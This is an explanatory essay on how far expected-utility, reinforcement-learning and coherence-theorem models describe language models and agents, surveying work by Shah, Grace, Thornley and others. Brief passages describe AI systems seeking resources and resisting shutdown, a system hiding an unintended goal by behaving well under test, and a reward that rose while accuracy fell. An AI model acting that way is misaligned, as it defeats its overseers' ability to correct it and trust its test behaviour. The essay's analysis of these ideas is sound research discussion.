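# Which AI systems formal models of agency and optimisation can usefully describe

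## The formal models and the kinds of AI system in question

In both decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent has a set of possible actions and a measure of how good each result would be, and it chooses the action with the best results on average. Economists apply this model to consumers and firms, and engineers apply it to robots and game-playing programs. Much of the argument about AI risk also relies on it. For example, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. That thesis is hard to state without assuming a system that has final goals.

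The leading AI systems are language models. Their developers first train them to predict text, which does not obviously involve pursuing a goal, and only later train them on reward. Researchers disagree about how well formal models of agency describe the resulting systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that developers build AI agents to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, which is also how economists model people. But they do not apply the economic models directly to AI agents, because nobody can be sure which objective a trained system ended up optimising. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective quantity that can be measured. In their view, a score for goal-directedness only indicates how well a particular formal model fits a particular system.

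### Utility and expected utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent is an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. The mathematics asks for much less. It needs a set of acts, a set of outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each act, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act A is then the probability-weighted average

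EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. An expected utility maximiser is a system whose choices always have the highest expected utility for some utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Without the umbrella, the walker gets wet if it rains, with utility 0, and otherwise stays dry with free hands, with utility 10. The expected utility of leaving it at home is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with utility 5, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it.

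If the utilities are changed to 2 for wet, 8 for dry and free, and 4 for dry and encumbered, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4, so the advice is reversed. The numbers must therefore measure how much better one outcome is than another. The only changes guaranteed to preserve every choice are multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant. A machine's ranking of outcomes is thus not enough to determine its utility function, and the machine must also choose between gambles.

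Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and preferences need not be selfish. A utility function also doesn't imply pleasure or any other feeling. Attributing a utility function to a program is a way of summarising what the program picks, or would pick.

### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

The walker makes one decision, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) deals with long sequences of decisions, each of which can change the situation for the next. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent acts, its environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be random, in which case it gives a probability for each action.

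The standard mathematical form for this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

For example, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in small mazes on square grids between 7 and 15 cells wide. The states are the cells, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action that would run into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The reward could be 1 for reaching the goal cell and 0 for everything else, which Murphy calls a goal-conditioned MDP.

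An agent in an MDP collects a reward at each step, and its return is the discounted total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 favours speed. With γ at 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Murphy points out that picking such a policy is an instance of maximising expected utility. The outcomes are now whole histories of states and actions, and the return of each history serves as its utility. This is the bridge between the two theories, and it is why writers on AI risk move between "reward" and "utility" so easily.

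Utility represents an agent's preferences, but it is less clear whether reward belongs to the agent or to its environment. Murphy's book describes it both ways. In an early diagram, the agent computes reward internally by comparing its state with its own goal. In the definition of an MDP a few pages later, the environment sends the reward to the agent. Someone solving the equations can ignore this difference, but it matters for understanding what a trained system pursues. Neither description quite fits language models, because training software computes the reward and uses it to reinforce behaviour, and the finished model ordinarily runs without it. The reward may also diverge from what the developers hoped to measure. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

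A further gap between the formalism and real machines is that in most practical tasks an agent observes only part of the state, as a robot in a corridor sees only what is in front of it. The theory covers this case with partially observable MDPs, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in. But Murphy describes computing an optimal policy exactly in this case as "wildly intractable". So outside small problems, "maximiser" is at best an approximate description, and it is more useful to ask how good the approximation is.

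Optimisation, finally, is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. Training a network is optimisation, because an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix how it responds to inputs, so that its outputs score better on a measure the developers picked. A finished system may also optimise while it runs, as a chess program does when it compares lines of play before moving, but training a network by optimisation does not by itself guarantee that the network will do this. Murphy's general scheme separates learning from acting, with a policy that acts at every step and a learning algorithm that updates the policy's parameters on a slower timescale.

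### Four kinds of system

Researchers built the RL formalism for game-playing and control agents, and they train these agents' policies by reward from the start. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, learned by playing against itself. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), AlphaZero's developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input. Its engineers also programmed it to look ahead during play, using a tree search over possible continuations. They specified its objective as winning the game, so nobody has to infer that objective from its behaviour.

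A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats it as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. This training has no environment in the RL sense, because the model's predictions don't change the next line of the training document, and it gives no reward for causing any outcome.

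A base model nevertheless has a policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model's probability distribution over tokens. Anything that turns inputs into outputs has a policy, so this description is useful only when there is also a reward.

Reward enters in post-training, when developers turn a base model into something more useful. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, is still imitation, because the model learns to predict the text of good example answers. In the second, preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, often using a second network trained to predict those judgements. The third is RL with verifiable rewards.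 The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt with a test such as a unit test on code or an exact match with a known answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Verma describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and verifiable rewards as teaching judgement.

A language-model agent is a post-trained model inside a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, the result is added to the model's text, and the model writes again. Building this loop doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same model can be used as both a chatbot and an agent. Chai and Railton describe an agent that buys a cinema ticket for its user. Without step-by-step instructions, it might look up showtimes, read reviews, recall what the user has liked before, and pay. They also note that,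 for now, the end goal mostly comes from the person in charge, while the system has freedom over its sub-goals and plans. The goal is usually a sentence in the prompt, which is very different from a reward function. But developers can also run RL on the loop itself and reward whole sequences of tool use, so that training adjusts the model to succeed at long tasks as well as to give good single answers.

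The leading systems in late 2026 belong to all of the last three kinds at once. They begin as text predictors, go through a great deal of RL, and then run as agents on long tasks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistants. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

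RL agents like AlphaZero and imitators of human text used to be separate systems, and people could argue about which kind future AI would resemble. Single systems are now trained in both ways, and both kinds of training affect the same parameters. Anyone making an argument about "RL agents" or "language models" therefore has to specify which behaviour it concerns and which part of the training shaped that behaviour.

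### Three claims about maximising

Someone who calls an AI system a maximiser may be making any of three claims. The description claim is that the system's behaviour fits the maximisation of some utility function. The selection claim is that training favoured this behaviour because it scored well on that function, or on something close to it. The internal-computation claim is that the system internally represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it.

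The maze shows that one of these claims can hold without the others. Arghal and colleagues used A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to find the optimal policy for their grids. A program that walks the maze by A\* behaves optimally and searches for the goal, but training never selected it for anything. A second program could look up the same moves in a table, one per cell, and behave identically without searching. The selection claim is true by construction of a small network trained on reward in a single maze, but the network may have learned only "right, right, down", in which case it will walk into a wall if the maze is mirrored. AlphaZero is unusual, and unlike language models, in that the selection claim and the internal-computation claim hold more or less by design, and its strength at chess and Go makes the description claim a good approximation.

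*Evidence for the description claim* comes from choices and performance. An experimenter can offer a model many pairs of options, fit a utility function to some of its choices and see whether the function predicts the rest. This prediction is essential because, with enough freedom, some utility function will fit any behaviour after the fact. The experimenter can also set a task whose optimal policy is known and count how often the model's moves agree with it. Researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B this way in a maze. The model's instructions set the goal, it earned no reward for its steps, and the researchers used the MDP to assess its moves.

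Behavioural tests have two limits. First, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. Second, behaviour that fits one goal usually fits similar goals too. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a single victory doesn't show whether a tennis player was trying to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time.

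Evidence for the selection claim comes from what the training data contained, what the reward measured, and how much of each kind of training the model had. Experiments that train copies of one model on different rewards and compare the results provide better evidence. Behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model can act like an expected utility maximiser after training on text about expected utility theory, without any reward having selected for the utility function in question. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose much as the theory predicts, but note that the models had trained on economics textbooks. Outsiders know least about the training of the systems that matter most. Lambert says that the open literature on post-training has large gaps, and that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming infeasible for researchers without large resources.

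*Evidence for the internal-computation claim* has to come from inside the system. Researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from them, such as where the model places the goal in the maze or which moves it will make next. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to show that the network uses it, an experimenter has to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes in the expected way. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so some of the search may take place in readable text, and "internal" has to cover that text as well as the activations.

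Safety researchers have a particular reason to distinguish the description claim from the internal-computation claim. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a goal its developers never intended could behave well in every test if good behaviour happened to serve that goal. A utility function fitted to its test behaviour would then predict its behaviour in further tests well, but could be badly wrong once good behaviour no longer served the goal.

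## Theory: coherence theorems and the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function

Many writers on AI risk have thought that mathematics more or less guarantees the description claim. A guarantee would make experiments on the claim unnecessary. They argue that a system which fails to maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a capable enough system won't do this, so it will behave like an expected utility maximiser. If they are right, the theory applies to AlphaZero, language-model agents and whatever replaces them, however developers train them.

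### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms in roughly this form:

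- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

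Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a gain. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change which one the agent prefers. People often break this axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out. Many would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

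Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). An agent whose preferences break any axiom therefore has no such function.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices more compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and an observer might have to record the agent's choice in each. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers determine every choice between them. The axioms allow any ten numbers, and the proof doesn't involve intelligence or the loss of money.

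### From money pumps to maximisers

A trader can use a money pump to take money from a system with circular preferences. Take a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that will pay 1 unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays 1 unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again but has lost 3 units, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

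Circular preferences can come from a way of choosing that seems reasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), which defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, opens with an example set in 1955. A job candidate pays a dean $20 to swap a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000. Someone could easily prefer the better title when the salaries are close and the higher salary when the gap is large, and these preferences can form a circle.

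*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) extends the idea from circular preferences to trade-offs in general. In its example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had 3 more apples and just as many oranges. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky argues that whenever someone's trades fit no set of relative values, some rearrangement of those trades would have left that person with strictly more.

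In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as the budget allows, so he must spend as if a life had a consistent price. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then fit his behaviour equally well, and Yudkowsky stresses that the administrator may have no price in mind at all. So the argument, even if it works, supports only the description claim and gives no reason to expect a represented goal or a search inside the system.

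Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But a machine much more capable than its observers may have no lapses they can find, in which case they might as well treat it as coherent. Similarly, a weak chess player's best forecast is that a stronger player will make good moves. Thornley notes that writers typically go on from this coherence to predict that such machines will gather power and resources and resist shutdown.

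### Shah's objection

In 2018 Shah published an objection that turns on what counts as an outcome. Let an outcome be an entire history of the world, including everything the system does in it, and define

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happens, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A utility function can give 1, its maximum, to whatever the system did. If chance affects events, the function can give 1 to every history in which the system acts, at each point, as it actually would there, so the system is certain to score 1.

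A robot whose motors follow a random number generator might lie on the floor and twitch. Its twitching is optimal under a utility function that ranks whatever the robot actually does above everything else. If the robot breaks down, breaking down at that moment was optimal too. The system that paid 3 to get from A back to A also maximises a utility function, one that ranks that round trip above everything else. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives a more familiar case. An airline hasn't money-pumped a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back, since the passenger wanted to see Paris and then come home.

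Every behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that a system is an expected utility maximiser doesn't help predict what it will do. It also doesn't show that the system is goal-directed, since some behaviour plainly isn't. Nor does it show that the system is dangerous. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to secure electricity and spare parts. A robot that just twitches on the floor, without having that goal, has no such reason, although its behaviour also maximises some utility function.

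Shah gives another reason for suspicion. In a fully predictable world, an AI that could foresee every result of its actions would never face a real lottery, and the axioms would amount to little more than transitivity (if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C). Such an AI would presumably be no safer than one that faced uncertainty. Anyone who derives the danger from the theorem alone therefore has to derive it from transitivity, which seems far too weak to support that conclusion.

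None of this was meant to show that advanced AI will lack goals. Shah grants that nobody would bother to build an intelligent machine that only twitches, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from decision theory. In a later exchange with Thornley, Shah said that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI and that they do not rest on coherence.

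### Narrowing the utility function

The obvious fix is to allow only utility functions over world states (snapshots of the world at a moment), rather than over histories. This rules out Shah's function, so a system that pays 3 to end up with A again has simply lost 3.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, finds several faults in this repair. Some ordinary goals concern histories. If an author wants at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand, there may be no single snapshot that shows whether they succeeded. A system also never returns to exactly the same state, so real choices can never reveal circular preferences among exact states. After a circular trip, for example, a traveller is older and has new memories. An observer can sensibly decide that such differences don't matter and count the first and last states as the same, but that decision doesn't follow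 from any theorem. Finally, even with snapshots, any behaviour is optimal for a system that is indifferent between all of them.

A defender can try to make the observer's decision less arbitrary by treating two histories as the same outcome when no process likely to produce an AI would distinguish between them. No such process would distinguish between the random sequences a robot's twitches might follow, so no permitted utility function could single out the actual sequence. This gives the claim some content. Ngo answers that the grouping depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add very little once someone has those facts. That seems right to me about the theorem, but it doesn't refute the empirical argument.

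Ronny Fernandez proposed a different restriction, based on how useful a utility function is for prediction. Most people can predict a chess program's next move better by asking what they would play if they wanted to win than by tracing its code by hand. But a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot as well as a long one that models the world and finds the action with the highest score. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it, or the shortest program that predicts it, treats it as an expected utility maximiser.

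Shah replied that the first of these tests proves too much, because many people with no technical training can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, yet those laptops won't take over the world. The test partly measures the observer's ignorance. This objection applies less to the second test, because the length of a program doesn't depend on what any particular observer knows, and the choice of programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount. The second test is also closer to the formal measures of agency in the next section. The original argument needed to show that every capable system will pass, but this test can't show that in advance because it has to be applied to a particular system.

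Other defenders of coherence arguments appeal to counterfactual behaviour, meaning what a system would do in situations it never encounters. A bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and the claim that it uses this energy efficiently could turn out to be wrong. Shah agrees that claims about maximisation have content in cases like this, where an investigator can name the resources and study the system. But someone who knows only that some future AI will be intelligent has no record of its counterfactual choices.

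Even a complete list of what a system would do after every possible history fits Shah's function, which can reward each of those actions. The list can test whether a utility function describes the system only if the investigator first fixes which outcomes count as the same. Experimenters who offer a language model the same few outcomes in many combinations do fix this, so their results can fail to fit any utility function over those outcomes.

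### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. Shah's function shows only that an observer can always interpret the system as coherent. Whether it is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is much more likely to move once the couple resolves the disagreement.

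Grace gives a similar example with software. An assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for something no better than the original deal. The program may value that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then both the program and its developers have a reason to change how it makes these choices.

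The pressure towards coherence could act through the system itself, through the people or processes that produce it, or through competition with more coherent rivals. Training on reward may act through the second route. If the reward depends on later results, training will penalise a strategy that wastes effort by going in circles, but only where the waste lowers the reward. The strength of this argument for the selection claim therefore depends on what the developers chose to reward.

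Grace also guesses at the direction of change. A creature that trades one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, rather than come to value one exact sequence of trades. As it stops undoing its own work, it will push harder towards whatever it already favoured, and so look more goal-directed.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which this pressure would lead a system to reform itself: the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, it must respond to the loss by becoming coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace admits that humans still make Allais's pair of choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure may often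 be too weak to matter.

Ngo replies that nobody has a satisfactory account of inner preferences. Grace's attempt roughly counts something inside a system as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes. This still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Theorems about health points might be true and even useful, say for deciding which patients to treat first, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Ngo thinks utility is a similarly poor guide to how an AI's mind works.

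I find this convincing about design but less convincing about Grace's modest claim, which requires only that some systems contain parts that work against each other. Researchers can look for such parts without first defining preference.

Shah concedes more in a reply to Grace, agreeing that coherence may well make a system care more consistently if it already cares about things to some degree. Shah doubts the earlier step, from "intelligent" to "cares about things at all", and gives GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, as a system that may be intelligent without caring about anything. Grace likewise allows that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences. Their positions are quite close, since neither thinks that coherence can give preferences to a system that has none.

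### Incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes the argument's first step. Many papers and posts cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a later one by Leonard Savage link axioms to utility functions and have nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show only that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into a sure loss, and they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

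The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes completeness, which requires that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can choose X over Y without having either attitude. Thornley tests for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will switch to whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness forbids such "preferential gaps", so an agent that has one has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

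A trader can try to money-pump such an agent. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also doesn't consider worse, and ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album won't then swap the album for the egg alone.

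The policy never makes the agent act against a preference either, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up A knowing that it will then choose between B and C. It would not have given up A if both were worse than A. So if B is worse than A, C is not, and the policy tells the agent to take C. The agent can't strictly prefer B to C, because A would then be better than B and B better than C, which would make C worse than A after all.

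Thornley's claim that some agents have no utility function is compatible with Shah's claim that every behaviour fits one, because they are talking about different outcomes. The agent that keeps the album maximises a function over whole histories, as everything does, but no assignment of numbers to the egg, the album and the dollar settles all its choices. The argument about AI needed a function that assigns numbers to outcomes of this second kind.

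In their exchange, Shah answered that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, its preferences contain no cycle of three worlds. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is far from enough to establish a utility function. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness too. The two ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left out a condition.

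In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument that an AI system that avoids exploitation must maximise expected utility. Bales thinks that working out where the argument goes wrong gives some insight into how to model advanced AI.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

In 2026, AI safety researchers disputed the concept of agency underlying the theorems. Sceptics hold that agency is more like "weed", a category that reflects what gardeners want, than a natural kind, which reflects how the world is divided, as chemical elements do. In their view, the word usefully sums up many facts about how people make decisions, but it may mislead when applied to a language model, whose behaviour mixes the habits of the base model with those of a persona. They complain that researchers treat the utility maximiser as the true form of agency, and then expect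 every real, muddled agent to develop towards it. They also worry that this expectation could be self-fulfilling if AI systems learn from their training text that agents are utility maximisers.

One reply is that the sceptics haven't said what a natural kind is. On a view that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in science, and agency then seems to qualify as well as many categories in biology do. Others argued that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce agents, which makes agency a fairly natural concept even if actual agents are loose collections of learned habits. Companies will also pay for AI that can run a business or trade shares on its own, so goal-directed systems may be built whatever safety researchers think of the concept.

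The reply most relevant to coherence is that the sceptics had picked the wrong target, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms belong to the theory of rationality and one can explain what an agent is without them. Other accounts of agency exist, including one that treats an agent as a coalition of parts with different aims. On this reply, one can give up the coherence argument entirely and still describe an AI system as pursuing goals. The sceptics largely accepted this distinction between rationality and agency, but suspected that many researchers still assume agents will inevitably try to become rational. That assumption holds only if something like Grace's pressure is strong, and nobody in these debates had measured that pressure.

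## Theory: formal measures of how far a system acts as an agent

Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. This resembles an older idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain the same thing in more than one way. On the physical stance, they predict it from what it is made of and the laws of physics. On the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. For Dennett, an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The observer needn't know anything about the system's insides, so measures built on this idea test the description claim and not the internal-computation claim.

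"Helps to predict" is vague, and Shah's construction always lets an observer find a goal that fits the behaviour afterwards. A useful measure must therefore compare the goal with a rival explanation and limit which goals the observer may propose.

### Comparing explanations of the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) begins with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a network that plays Go at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. If we judge systems by which description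 is simpler and predicts better, a system can be strongly agent-like without searching for anything.

To make this exact, Orseau and colleagues define a device as a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. An agent is a utility function plus the assumption that the system takes the best action for it, apart from occasional random errors. They give the two kinds of explanation equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

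P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the corresponding average over devices. In the most general version, each extra bit in the description of a goal or device halves its weight in the average. A utility function that lists everything the system did therefore gets a tiny weight, because its description is as long as the list.

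Weighting explanations by length limits how strongly observations can favour an agent explanation over a device explanation. A device can contain a planner, so anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by adding a fixed piece of program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. However long the observer watches, the device explanation is then worse by at most the fixed penalty for that extra length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well as length. But if planning time counts against devices and not agents, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. Whether a system is classed as an agent therefore depends partly on how the observer sets these penalties.

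For their experiments they used a simpler version, in which a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, it wants to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times more probable. The agent explanation was also nearly 100,000 times more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because no simple reaction would have got it there. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as an agent only when the hypotheses allowed for changes of goal.

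A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. Someone might have said that it wanted to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were four balloons, so this explanation was not tested.

A related proposal compares the ways in which a policy might have arisen. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe three ways of drawing a policy at random:

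- Pick every action at random.
- Give every transition between states a random reward, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly so.
- Do the same, but put rewards on only a few transitions.

A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that one of the later methods draws it, divided by the probability that an earlier one does. Nobody can enumerate all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives probability c to the more goal-directed method, the score is c / (1 − c), so a policy with c = 0.8 scores 4. Rewards are sparse because an observer who could reward every transition could make any policy optimal, which would make the measure trivial. When only a few transitions are rewarded, a policy usually has to plan some way ahead to collect the rewards.

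Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 random MDPs, each with ten states and four actions. Their classifiers could distinguish optimal policies from random ones, mostly because optimal policies seldom stay in one state and tend to pass through states with many exits. But the classifiers failed to distinguish policies optimal for sparse rewards from those optimal for dense rewards.

That failure weakens their test on a language model, which was meant to extend the sparse–dense comparison. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics, computing the training loss on one random token per text for some copies and on every token for others. A classifier based on the copies' activations correctly ordered models fine-tuned on a different mathematics dataset, from one token through ten tokens to all of them. But all these models learned to predict text, and they differed only in how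 many tokens counted towards the loss. The result is evidence that training leaves a detectable trace in a network, but it gives little reason to think that the one-token models pursue goals more than the others do.

### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A test that looks only at what a system does may take this rock for an agent, since the rock is optimal for stopping the water. The paper also points out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, describing it by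 a goal saves nothing, because a direct description of its behaviour is already so short.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its best choice is to go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

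A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, which is a strong assumption to make about a real system.

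Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. Similarly, RL training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, while a policy with fixed parameters generally won't adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which fits the selection claim better than the internal-computation claim.

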